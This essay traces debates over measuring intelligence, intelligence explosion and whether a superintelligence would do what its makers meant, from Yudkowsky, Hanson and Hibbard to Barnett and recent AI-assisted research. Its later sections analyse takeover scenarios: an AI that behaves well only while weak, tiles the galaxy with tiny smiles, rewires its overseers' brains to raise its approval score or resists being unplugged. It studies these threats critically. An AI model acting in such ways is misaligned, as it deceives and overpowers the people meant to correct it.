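The calculation needs a ranking, and people can easily invent one after seeing the outcome. If thirty coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, anyone could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. Hanson raised this problem at once, objecting that unless we have some idea which preferences are likely, we can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of something. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who makes a claim about a system's preferences must justify it with predictions made beforehand, much the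 same test that Sutton later took from Dennett. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he added that even a coin that always lands heads doesn't count as having a goal, because "it always lands heads" is a simpler description that predicts just as much.

This way of talking, like cousin_it's paperclip machine, avoided the objection that no machine is truly intelligent. Yudkowsky wrote that "you are still dead" if a merely mechanical program works out how to build molecular machines and wipes out humanity with them.

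### What the definition had to do

Hanson thought economists had better ways of measuring such things. Yudkowsky replied on 29 October with *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), which explains why he wanted this kind of definition.

Yudkowsky wanted a definition of intelligence that described what a system does, whatever it looks like. The Turing test doesn't provide one, just as knowing that a perfect imitation of a bird would fly doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. He also wanted to measure intelligence as a quantity, since an engineer needs to know how much lift a wing produces and how much more it needs to get off the ground. IQ is a quantity, but psychologists set its scale by comparing people with other people. He likened this to the Wright brothers testing their aircraft on a "Fly-Q" scale based on the average pigeon.

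Yudkowsky's measure depends on how a system ranks outcomes. Scoring each system by how much it values the outcome it gets would be simpler, but utilities, the numbers decision theorists give to outcomes, have an arbitrary scale. If you add 3 to all of a system's utilities, or multiply them all by 5, it makes exactly the same choices, so it is meaningless to say that one system's 50 is more than another system's 40. These changes don't affect rankings, so the fourth-favourite setting of the switches stays fourth and the machine still scores 8 bits. Yudkowsky could therefore compare systems with very different goals, as anyone worried about a machine with alien aims would need to do, but his measure left out how much better one outcome was than the next.

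Yudkowsky wanted a definition that gave credit for creative shortcuts and also worked as a practical test, but these requirements conflicted. In real life, a losing chess player can snatch the opponent's queen off the board or shoot the opponent. Nobody can list all the shortcuts possible in the real world, so nobody can count the outcomes and run the calculation. He admitted that he had more or less given up on a practical test. Like Legg and Hutter, he was offering an ideal that real tests could approximate.

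Finally, the definition should agree with common sense at the extremes. A system that could build a shell around its star should score very high, and one that couldn't build a wooden wagon, even if it had hands and wanted to, should not. Critics could attack this requirement most easily.

### Ten million identical bits

Legg had identified the weak point in September. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find, he wrote, if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find without such a slope. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, described how to construct problems that get larger without getting harder. For example, a machine might have a thousand dials with 1,024 positions each, where a setting counts as better the closer each dial is to zero. There are 1,024<sup>1,000</sup>, or 2<sup>10,000</sup>, settings, and only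 one is best, so a program that turns every dial down to zero exerts 10,000 bits of optimization power. With ten times as many dials, it would exert 100,000 bits without being any cleverer.

Ord turned the objection into a puzzle about two problems. In both, the system has to output ten million bits. In one of them, no two consecutive bits may be different. In the other, the bits have to make a nice-sounding song when a computer plays them as an MP3 file. The first problem has just two solutions, all zeros and all ones, so a system that solves it scores

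log₂(2<sup>10,000,000</sup> ÷ 2) = 9,999,999 bits.

Optimization power scores a system more highly when a smaller share of the possible outcomes would be as good as the one it achieves. A system that composes a pleasant song can therefore score lower than one that solves a problem with far fewer solutions, even if a few lines of code can solve that problem and composing the song is much harder.

Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looked easy to Ord because Ord's mind had invented, without apparent effort, the short program that solves it. A duller mind might have to struggle over every bit, yet find it very easy to sing MP3 files. Yudkowsky argued that the first problem really would be the harder of the two for a system that could only submit random guesses to a sealed box that tested them. He mistakenly called it "the alternating-bits problem", though the solutions to Ord's problem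 are constant strings. The slip doesn't affect the score, because there are also exactly two alternating strings.

He was right about a box that answers only yes or no. But another commenter pointed out that if the box also graded how good each guess was, a system could learn from the grades, and the string of bits would again be much easier than the song. Most real problems offer some feedback of this kind.

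Yudkowsky's general answer was that his critics were conflating how hard a problem feels, how much optimization power a system exerts on it, and how much intelligence the system uses to solve it. Deep Blue's programmers could win another game by pressing a button, but the machine still had to search through the moves. Legg was not persuaded, because Yudkowsky had introduced the number to quantify the power of a mind, and a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get an enormous score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

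Much of this disagreement was about words. Legg and Yudkowsky would have predicted the same behaviour from the program with the dials, and Yudkowsky had never equated optimization power with intelligence, which also had to be efficient and work across domains. But he had a formula only for optimization power, and he was relying on the efficiency and cross-domain requirements to defend it. Someone asked for a worked example that measured intelligence, not just optimization power, but nobody in that thread supplied one.

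The number of bits of optimization power can also be misleadingly small. A later commenter described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads the next time someone flips it. About half the possible outcomes satisfy that goal, so the AI can never exert much more than one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then encloses a star to power a search of the universe for any sign that it was tricked. Anyone who judged danger by this measure would class the AI as harmless.

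Another question was how much each outcome should count, which resembles the problem of the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula. Suppose the panel of switches is faulty and, left alone, settles into one of the machine's four preferred settings half the time. If we weight the settings by how often they would occur anyway, the machine's score drops from 8 bits to 1. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, also starts from what would happen if the system did nothing. That is sensible, but it makes the score depend on the panel as well as the machine.

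### Dividing by resources

Hanson's objections were about efficiency. He first asked how Yudkowsky would distinguish optimization power from wealth, a problem the 2011 chapter illustrated with Bill Gates's ten billion dollars. Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used, and the chapter adopted this solution. Evolution also scores lower on this measure, because it needed billions of years to produce its designs.

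Hanson replied that this division "makes little sense". He suggested a production function, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a task depends on each of its inputs and features. A factory owner can use one to work out how much another worker, another machine, or a better layout with the same workers and machines would add to output. A single ratio of output to resources can't separate these effects.

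The arithmetic supports him. A crude searcher that tries settings at random and keeps the best can expect a result worth about 10 bits after 1,024 tries and about 20 bits after a million. Its yield falls from roughly one bit per hundred tries to one per fifty thousand, though its procedure never changes. Counting bits per second doesn't help either. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted *Measuring Optimization Power* on LessWrong, Richard Kennaway suggested a rate of that kind but immediately saw that a faster clock would raise it, even though no amount of extra speed will make a desk calculator intelligent.

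Yudkowsky himself raised a problem with dividing optimization power by total resources. If one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion steps of arithmetic, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, their ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. He conceded that the division was "handwaving", more a reminder to pay attention to resources than something anyone could calculate. He wrote that he might have to be content with a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds can't be ranked. For instance, one program might get 40 bits from a trillion steps and 45 from two trillion, while another gets 30 and then 80. The first does better with a trillion steps and the second with two trillion, so neither is simply more intelligent.

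Yudkowsky did not concede that economics had the answer. To find out what one more unit of a resource adds, an economist also has to divide output by input, if only at the margin. Economists can do this for steel or labour because one unit is as good as another, but a second copy of a computer file is worth hardly anything to someone who has the first. Market prices put a value on unlike things only because people in the market have already valued them, which Yudkowsky called palming the problem off on hedge funds. Prices can't be used to measure how smart the whole economy is. What employers pay for a high IQ reflects only differences among people, so, as he suggested, it can't be used to compare people with chimpanzees.

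He also considered the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's idea that a well-run AI ought to move computing power between its tasks until the last unit is equally useful in each, which would give it a kind of internal currency. But an outsider who sees an odd balance between resources such as processor time and memory can't tell whether the AI has allocated them well or badly.

This exchange went better than most because Yudkowsky gave up part of his proposal when he saw the argument against it. But he revised a way of measuring machines, not an expectation about what they would do.

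### Feeding intelligence back into itself

People who feared an intelligence explosion wanted a quantity so they could reason about feedback. Suppose programmers improve an AI by 100 units, and each unit of improvement lets it find another half unit. It gains 50 more, then 25, and so on, and the total never quite reaches 200. If each unit instead leads to one and a half more, the gains are 100, 150, 225 and so on, and the eleventh is over 5,700. In *New report* (2013), a summary of his later paper on the subject, Yudkowsky called this the question of returns on cognitive investment. He wanted to know how much an investment in thinking returns, whether an AI can reinvest the returns to make itself smarter, and whether the gains then shrink away or keep growing.

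The calculation works only if all the gains are in the same thing. If "intelligence" means many separate skills, an AI might become much better at writing code but find that its next improvement depends on choosing good experiments or waiting for them to finish. Defining intelligence as a single quantity hides this possibility. Bits of optimization power don't solve this problem, because they only measure a result. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) observes that nobody can use the definition of optimization power to identify the pace of AI development.

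Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the feedback at the end of 2008. The book of their debate begins with Hanson's post "Fund UberTool?" from 12 November. Hanson asked readers whether they would invest in a company that claimed its tools were so good at improving one another that it could work on them in private for a while and then outcompete everyone else. He later offered a real case, that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team invented the mouse and other aids to thinking and used them in its own work, but it did not leave the rest of the industry behind.

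Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools were limited because they left the user's brain unchanged. A mouse helps a programmer, but the programmer's brain still does most of the programming. An AI that rewrote its own code would be improving the system that makes the improvements. He also drew on human evolution. *New report* cites the long period of growth in hominid brains as evidence that extra brain was becoming more worthwhile, presumably because its wiring was improving too.

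Hanson expected an economy run by simulated human brains to double every few weeks or months, but he doubted that one project could produce such fast growth alone. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of a "local" explosion, in which a small team with an AI system starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds one big innovation in the AI's architecture, and quickly pulls ahead. Hanson thought a capable mind consists mostly of many separate bits of knowledge and skill. He expected different groups to develop these and then sell, share or copy them, so no group would get far ahead.

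Without using the word "intelligence", they would still have disagreed about whether one team's AI might improve itself faster than rivals could copy the improvements or make their own. An economist writing at Econlib (2013) took Hanson's side, but only conditionally. The economist argued that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and in many places, and was surprised that Hanson had so readily granted that it was plausible. The economist thought that we learn more about the world by observing it than by imagining it. Hanson has since made a similar appeal to observation, suggesting in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) that firms are already a kind of superintelligence and that they improve only slowly.

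### Intelligence as "betterness"

That podcast takes its title from "The Betterness Explosion", a post in which Hanson attacked the word "intelligence". Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists the post among Hanson's main writings on AI and dates it to 21 June 2011.

Hanson argued roughly as follows. People can be better or worse at things, including improving themselves. Someone who discovered a general theory of betterness could use it to get better, use that improvement to get better still, and soon surpass everyone at everything. Few people worry about this. We don't believe in a general theory of betterness that powerful, because a better cup of tea and a better car have very little in common. Hanson claimed that "intelligence", as people use the word when they discuss intelligence explosions, is nearly as broad as betterness, so a comprehensive theory of one would be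 much the same as a comprehensive theory of the other. He accepted that such theories can exist but thought they were unlikely to add great power.

One reader objected that Hanson had chosen an empty concept, betterness, and then treated intelligence as if it were equally empty. The reader argued that nobody could build a mechanism for betterness in general, but there might well be mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour, and improving those would improve performance on many tasks at once. Others pointed out that people cannot rewire their own brains, so the failure of self-help readers to take over the world is weak evidence about programs that can edit themselves. In support of Hanson, one commenter noted that it is hard to make an already polished computer game run even 20% faster, and that improvements usually become harder to find as they accumulate.

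Stated without either word, the question is whether one change to a machine can make it better at a wide range of mental tasks. Larger language models tend to be better at many tasks at once, which largely settles that question against Hanson. But most of their improvement came from companies buying more computers and data and from researchers' ideas. An intelligence explosion would require the models themselves to produce a growing share of the gains, and test scores alone can't show whether they do.

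### Chollet and the octopus

In November 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a situation, including the body, surroundings, upbringing, tools and other people, rather than being a property of a brain or a program. He wondered whether a human brain born into an octopus's body would learn to move its eight limbs. Most of what an educated person can do comes from civilisation, he argued, so an engineer who improves only the brain is like a factory owner who speeds up the conveyor belt and expects the factory to produce more.

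He added that we can already observe self-improving systems. Scientists, for example, build instruments and theories that help them do more science. Yet in his view scientific progress had been roughly linear because each advance leads to new bottlenecks, even though the number of scientists and their spending had grown exponentially.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that people are much more general than Chollet allowed, since they reached the moon although nothing in their ancestors' surroundings prepared them for it. He added that the brain matters as well as the situation, as an upbringing that turns a child into a scientist does not do the same for a chimpanzee. His earlier answer about Engelbart still applies to the history of science, because scientists have improved nearly everything about their work except their own brains.

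Part of this dispute is about where to draw the boundary of an intelligent system, a problem Yudkowsky's readers had run into in 2008. One of them imagined two computers buried on the moon, identical down to the software, only one of which has enough energy within reach to dig itself out. Judged by the outcomes they bring about, the two differ enormously in optimization power, which raises the question of whether the energy should count as part of the mind. Much like Chollet, Yudkowsky argued in the same thread that producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, not just one crew of people, which was why he preferred to speak of optimization *processes*.

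Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much an AI could gain by improving its own software while its chips, experiments and the rest of the world stayed much the same. Chollet thought it would soon hit a bottleneck, while Yudkowsky thought it could improve a lot first.

### What AI has done for AI research

By 2026 AI companies could check their own records for the feedback. That October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, though AI was writing most of its production code. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

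If writing code takes up a third of a project and AI makes that part instantaneous, the project still takes two thirds of the original time, so researchers work only one and a half times as fast. They would speed up more only if AI also took over other parts, such as deciding what to try. Chollet had this sort of bottleneck in mind.

A few weeks later the lab's current chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. In an interview that The News International (2026) covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, he called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That phrase doesn't measure the effect. His claim and the October report give rather different impressions of the company, though both could be true if the help is recent or if the lab would otherwise have slowed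 down.

OpenAI's records show a clearer change. Cotra and colleagues at the evaluator METR calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling seven times as fast since early 2026. Standard scaling laws would suggest the opposite, since each further reduction should take more compute than the last. An intelligence explosion might begin like this, but a few good human ideas or a burst of spending could produce the same curve, and the curve alone isn't enough to determine how much of the work AI did. OpenAI itself wrote that an avalanche of AI-driven advances in pretraining could conceivably start in 2027.

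Forecasters still disagree widely. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate would have benefited from more forecasts like these, because in 2029 people will be able to check field by field whether AI has surpassed human experts, without agreeing on what intelligence is.

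They could check the feedback sooner. A lab could give two similar teams the same computing budget and the same target, such as a certain loss on a fixed sample of text, and allow only one team to use AI. The time taken without AI divided by the time taken with it would be the speed-up, including the effect of any bottlenecks. The lab could repeat the trial with each new generation of models. If the ratio stayed at 1.5, that would mean AI was a useful tool, while a rise from 1.5 to 3 to 10 would look like the process Good described. Even then, Hanson might be right that no single project would get far ahead of the rest, since rivals with similar models could be speeding up just as much.

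## Whether a superintelligence would understand what people meant

An intelligence explosion would be good if the resulting machine did what its makers wanted. Many people in these debates expected that it would, because a mind far better than ours at everything would surely be better at working out what we meant. Yudkowsky thought this was a dangerous mistake. He argued about it with Hibbard for years, and Loosemore later took Hibbard's side. Hibbard and Loosemore thought the machine Yudkowsky feared would have to be stupid, although all three agreed on most of what it would know.

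### Tiny smiling faces

In 2001 Hibbard suggested building superintelligent machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and to value the happiness they recognised. Experts in human behaviour would train them to recognise it. On SL4 in May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the AI would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. Hibbard began his answer by saying that the essence of intelligence is a model that simulates the world.

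Three years later Yudkowsky put a similar case, with smiley faces, into the draft chapter on AI risk that Hibbard answered on four mailing lists at once. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Programmers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones.
2. They build an AI whose goal is to produce as much as possible of whatever the network classifies as smiling.
3. No training picture shows a smiley face the size of a molecule, so the training doesn't settle how the network will classify one. It may well count as a smile.
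4. While the AI is weak, it can get more smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work.
5. Once it can build things out of molecules, tiny faces are a far cheaper source of smiles than people are, and it fills the galaxy with them.

Hibbard rejected the third step, writing on 5 June 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people are, which would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky called this reply indignant and reprinted it in *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), Hibbard pointed out that even simple networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. He then accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing an AI that was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to make that distinction.

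The part of the AI that predicts what will happen may represent the tiny faces quite accurately as specks of matter that feel nothing. The network that scores outcomes may still give them the highest score, and in this design the AI acts on the score. There is no contradiction if separate parts do the predicting and the scoring, just as a diet cola still tastes sweet to someone who knows it contains no sugar.

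Hibbard's remaining proposal was to build a better recogniser. Yudkowsky explained on 6 June that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that the chapter singled Hibbard out because he had published his. Yudkowsky also said the problem applied generally to learning from labelled examples and rewards, and that Hibbard could always appeal to an unspecified algorithm that avoided it. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had shown only particular examples with primitive networks, not a general problem.

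Both complaints were fair, and people could have settled part of the dispute by experiment, because that part concerns how a trained network treats things unlike anything it was trained on. Later results support Yudkowsky's third step. Researchers can make adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so that an image model misreads them when no person would. But *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that such models may still be reliable enough for real use, even on unfamiliar pictures. This is more reassuring for a network that sorts photographs than for Yudkowsky's AI, which would itself be searching for whatever the network scores most highly.

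### Loosemore's two kinds of mind

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) called Hibbard's reaction "quite reasonable". In a version posted on LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he called it the majority lay opinion. The first title refers to an AI that is told to make people happy and puts them all on a dopamine drip. In a variant by Muehlhauser, the AI rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarked that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, whereas Muehlhauser called a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

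Loosemore thought his opponents had one kind of design in mind, which he named Canonical Logical AI. An AI of this kind stores knowledge as symbols, each standing for something definite in the world, and combines them by logical rules into statements with degrees of truth. A separate part holds the AI's goals, written as the same kind of statement, and assigns a number to every possible state of the world. The AI acts to make the expected number as high as possible.

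Loosemore preferred a design he called Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. Its basic units mean little individually, but many weak constraints connect them, and they keep adjusting until they satisfy as many of these as they can. The system's motives would work the same way. In the first design, for example, "happiness" might be one symbol with one definition, and a plan that met the definition would win. In the second, it would be connected to consent, freedom, boredom and everything else the system had learned about people, so a plan to put people in jars would conflict with thousands of constraints at once. Loosemore counted no working general intelligences of the first type and about seven billion of the second, all of them human.

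Loosemore argued that the dangerous AIs in his opponents' stories also needed what he called the "doctrine of logical infallibility". An AI built on this doctrine cannot consider that its reasoning has gone wrong, even when it sees evidence that its conclusion is unsound. When the programmers tell the nanny that the drip is obviously a design error, it has to reply that it doesn't care. Yet a superintelligence would know that it was fallible, because some of its symbols would have unclear meanings, its probabilities would contain errors, and it would have to cut its searches short for lack of time. Loosemore concluded that it would notice the contradiction on its first day and redesign itself as a swarm.

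This is the weakest step in the paper. A machine that notices a flaw in its design will repair it only if the design gives it a reason to, and the dispute was about whether the design would.

Loosemore also complained that people were hijacking definitions of "intelligence", and that Legg and Hutter had tried to "legislate away" the ordinary meaning, which he said should start from what seven billion people do. He had made a similar objection to Hutter's mathematics in 2007. But little in this argument depends on the word "intelligence". If everyone had said "a machine that can defeat any attempt to stop it" instead, Loosemore would still have denied that the goal system his opponents described could run such a machine, and they would still have disagreed.

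### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of objection in a 2011 paper, which Loosemore quotes at length. He thought that even competent programmers tend to imagine an AI as "a ghost-in-the-machine". They picture an agent with its own good sense that reads its code as a set of instructions and reinterprets any line the programmer got wrong. In Yudkowsky's view, the AI consists of its code, so there is no separate agent to read it. The AI would check its code against the programmers' wishes only if some other piece of code made it do so.

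Loosemore replied that the programmers could simply write that other piece. Yudkowsky had called such checking an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found it odd that an AI that was supposed to ask before acting would rewire the programmers' brains before asking.

The answer depends on how the programmers write the check. If it is a gate that blocks every plan until they approve it, Loosemore is right, because rewiring their brains is itself a plan that needs approval. If it is a score that rises with their satisfaction, the AI can raise the score by rewiring them. The dispute had therefore become an engineering question about whether anyone could write a gate that a very capable machine would not find a way around, and neither Loosemore nor his opponent took it much further.

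Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gave Yudkowsky's reply its best-known form in a 2013 LessWrong essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". It opens with a parody in which someone asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. He reasons that the genie can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, since it was a superintelligence, and that it can't have hated him unless somebody made it that way. He concludes that the disaster is impossible, but he overlooks the possibility that the genie understood him perfectly and was aiming at something else.

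Bensinger's main argument was that the programmers have to write the AI's first version, which he called the seed, before anything exists that is clever enough to tell them what to write. They can't instruct it to become friendly once it understands friendliness, because they must first put "friendliness" into code, and at that stage neither they nor the seed understand it well. The superintelligence that grows out of the seed will see their mistake, but will judge it by the goal it already has.

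MIRI's research agenda drew a comparison from biology. People can understand that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction without adopting that purpose as their own or deciding that contraceptives are abhorrent.

In the comments, Loosemore denied arguing that an AI too dumb to understand an order to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous. He argued instead that an AI that cannot grasp that "make humans happy" gives people some say in the matter has failed to understand a subject that fills much of human literature. To take over, it would have to master many other subtleties, including how to stop people from unplugging it. He saw no reason to expect it to pass all those tests after failing the first one "like a village idiot".

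If someone asked Bensinger's genie whether people would object to the dopamine drip, it could answer correctly and explain why. Its flaw is the wrong goal, rather than the gap in knowledge that Loosemore described.

### Whether Loosemore had defined the danger away

Several critics accused Loosemore of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. In the standard example, someone claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, is shown one who does, and answers that no *true* Scotsman would. MIRI had claimed that a superintelligence might put everyone on a drip, and Loosemore seemed to be answering that no true superintelligence would, which would make superintelligence safe by definition.

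Loosemore answered with an analogy about a sea slug. If one person claims that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, another isn't cheating by saying that no sea slug could have, because there are good reasons to think such a small, soft animal can't bite through bone. Loosemore believed he had reasons of the same kind, since a machine so bad at using context that it could tolerate a glaring contradiction in its goals would show the same weakness everywhere else.

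The defence is sound up to a point, because it replaces a definition with a claim about how machines work. Later in the same discussion, Loosemore made this claim more precise. He accepted that some planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the crazy behaviour in the stories, but argued that they would do so throughout the AI's development, so it would never learn enough about the world to outsmart anybody. On this view, an AI's abilities suffer when its goals go badly wrong, whereas Yudkowsky expected that they often would not suffer.

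Another commenter suggested that Loosemore had misnamed the doctrine, because an AI can be humble about its beliefs and still have a goal that no argument can change. If someone has programmed it to give people a certain brain chemistry, it may welcome advice about chemistry, but it will treat remarks about true happiness as irrelevant. A third commenter thought the two sides were using "goal" differently. One side meant a goal with every detail already specified, as if the instruction to make people happy included a vast file on what happiness is. The other meant a rough aim whose details the AI would have to investigate, so it would want to know what its makers had meant. Loosemore agreed that MIRI did not think an AI would believe itself infallible. He said he had only labelled the behaviour MIRI described.

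### Three claims in one

The phrase "it would understand what we meant" runs together three claims, and a person can accept any one of them without the next.

| Claim | Hibbard and Loosemore | Yudkowsky and Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence will know what people meant | Yes | Yes |
| People can obtain a usable statement of what they meant, in time to build it in | Hibbard: yes, by training a recogniser. Loosemore: many weak constraints would do instead | Very hard |
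| The AI will act on it | Yes, if competent people build it | Only if its makers manage to give it that goal |

Nobody listed in the table disputes the first claim, but most of the discussion of stupidity was about it. Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human face, and Yudkowsky did not need to deny this.

The real disagreement was over the other two. On 7 June 2006 Hibbard came close to saying so on SL4, when he took up the view that reinforcement learning can succeed at intelligence but must fail at friendliness. The best argument for that view came much later, from people defending MIRI's position. They argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. If it misunderstands chemistry, its experiments fail, and a flaw in its reasoning about one subject will probably show up in others. Wrong preferences aren't corrected in this way, since caring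 less about people doesn't make an AI worse at predicting the motion of the planets. This explains why an AI might gain knowledge without gaining good aims, but it doesn't show that good aims are out of reach, because developers can penalise behaviour they dislike if they notice it.

### What language models changed

The first claim, that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, has held up even for language models that fall well short of superintelligence. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, a man asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building, and the machine throws her out of it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could correctly identify that this was not what the son wanted.

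The second claim has caused more trouble. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that people at MIRI should now think alignment is easier than they once did. His argument was about value specification, which means writing down or learning a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. He stressed that he was not accusing them of having said that an AI would fail to understand human values. A mind may understand our values without providing such a function, because it may lie about what it knows or say nothing.

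Barnett thought that GPT-4 came close to providing a way to score outcomes by human values. A programmer can describe an outcome, ask whether it is good, and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's, which could then serve as the score in another system. He cited a good deal of evidence that MIRI had expected this to be difficult. In 2016 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's there, wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk a year later, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said that the first difficulty was how much Mickey had left out of the broom's objective.

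Barnett thought MIRI had treated two problems as hard: specifying a function that captures human values, and getting an AI to care about it. He argued that the first had turned out easier than expected, but he didn't conclude that alignment was easy.

All three people Yudkowsky was addressing replied in the comments, and at first all three thought he was making the claim he had disowned. He wrote that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. The complexity of human wishes mattered to him because someone has to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and a good predictive model doesn't do that. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine if anyone could build one, but the lack of them isn't what prevents anyone from building it.

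Soares thought the hard part was finding concepts that stay good when something very powerful optimises for them, and that sensible answers to ethical questions were the wrong standard. He doubted that ordinary people could supply such concepts directly either. When Barnett asked him for a prediction, he described training a next-generation model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines ought to do. He did not expect it to come up with the indirect schemes that alignment researchers later invented, such as having the machine work out what people would want after long reflection. He admitted that this only tangentially tested the ability he cared about, but somebody could run the experiment, which is more than most people offered in twenty years of these arguments.

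Once Barnett had clarified his point, Bensinger saw that it was new to him, but he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. Barnett cited a passage from a MIRI-linked reference site, presumably by Yudkowsky, about a function that would take a full physical description of the universe and return its true value. The passage says that having this function "probably solves the whole problem", which is good evidence that it mattered to MIRI. But that function would have to capture value "in all its glory", which is much more than the opinion of an average person.

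Another participant summarised Barnett's position as a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good, and Barnett agreed that this was reasonably accurate. A sceptic replied that a program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered. Nobody thinks that would solve part of alignment, the sceptic argued, so there is no reason to think asking GPT-4 does. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger is too slow to consult about every decision and doesn't know the context, while a language model can be part of the AI itself and share everything the AI knows. They were right that this makes a practical difference, but it doesn't help with a machine that has reasons to mislead its adviser.

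### Who had not seen it coming

In a remark that Barnett quotes, Bensinger, who was on MIRI's side, conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science in general. He called this an update to some of their models of AI. Yudkowsky said in his own reply that they had not expected GPT-4.

An exchange from 2010 suggests what Yudkowsky had expected. He came across the remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", replied "Well said" and wanted to remember the line. Anyone who believed this would expect machines to understand us only shortly before they could overpower us, leaving little time to use that understanding to make them safe. Barnett guessed that this was why specifying values had looked so hard. It would be the one clear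 case in the dispute of an expectation about machines that turned out wrong and that its holders admitted.

They did not agree that it should make them much more hopeful. Bensinger argued that to justify that much hope, someone had to show how good language ability would help people control a superintelligence. One reader suggested making an AI think in writing that people can read. Bensinger welcomed the example but didn't think it solved a major part of the problem.

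### Two meanings of "human values"

After reading the whole thread, one commenter thought that people were talking past each other because they meant two things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. Both GPT-4 and a random stranger can describe values in this sense. People at MIRI meant what humanity would arrive at after long, ideal reflection, which Yudkowsky called "coherent extrapolated volition". Nobody can look that up, and working it out would take new moral ideas, which the commenter thought was about as hard as original science and far beyond GPT-4. The commenter also wasn't sure that the second meaning was coherent.

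The dispute that began over the word "intelligence" had reappeared over the phrase "human values". Numbering the two senses, as Chalmers recommends, resolves part of it. Soares agreed that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at the first, and Barnett could agree that GPT-4 did not supply the second.

Barnett replied that the second sense was an aspiration, and that Yudkowsky himself had set a much lower bar for survival. In a later essay on why he expected disaster, Yudkowsky had written that even "please don't disassemble literally everyone" was too much to ask of current techniques. If that is all people need, ordinary human judgement ought to be enough, because ordinary people know that would be bad. The remaining disagreement is over how accurate a judge has to be before a powerful system can safely pursue whatever the judge rates highest.

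This might depend on how powerful the system is. Suppose that a model mistakes a terrible plan for a wonderful one once in a million plans. Someone who shows it ten plans has about one chance in 100,000 of meeting such a mistake. A machine that considers a billion plans will meet about a thousand of them, and if it picks the plan with the highest score, it may well pick one of those. A model that is excellent at judging plans in everyday use could therefore be dangerous when a powerful system searches for the plan it rates highest. Barnett accepted that odd errors might appear when a system optimises a human-level specification to the extreme, but hoped that millions of well-behaved AIs of about human ability would help to find them. Neither side said how low the error rate would have to be, and nobody seems to have measured it for plans of this kind.

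### Whether models act on what they know

A year after his post, Barnett restated its main point and regretted his careless language. He wrote that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly imagined that an AI would receive a goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and follow it rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Today's language models usually do what the user meant. This version is about behaviour, so it belongs to the third claim as much as the second.

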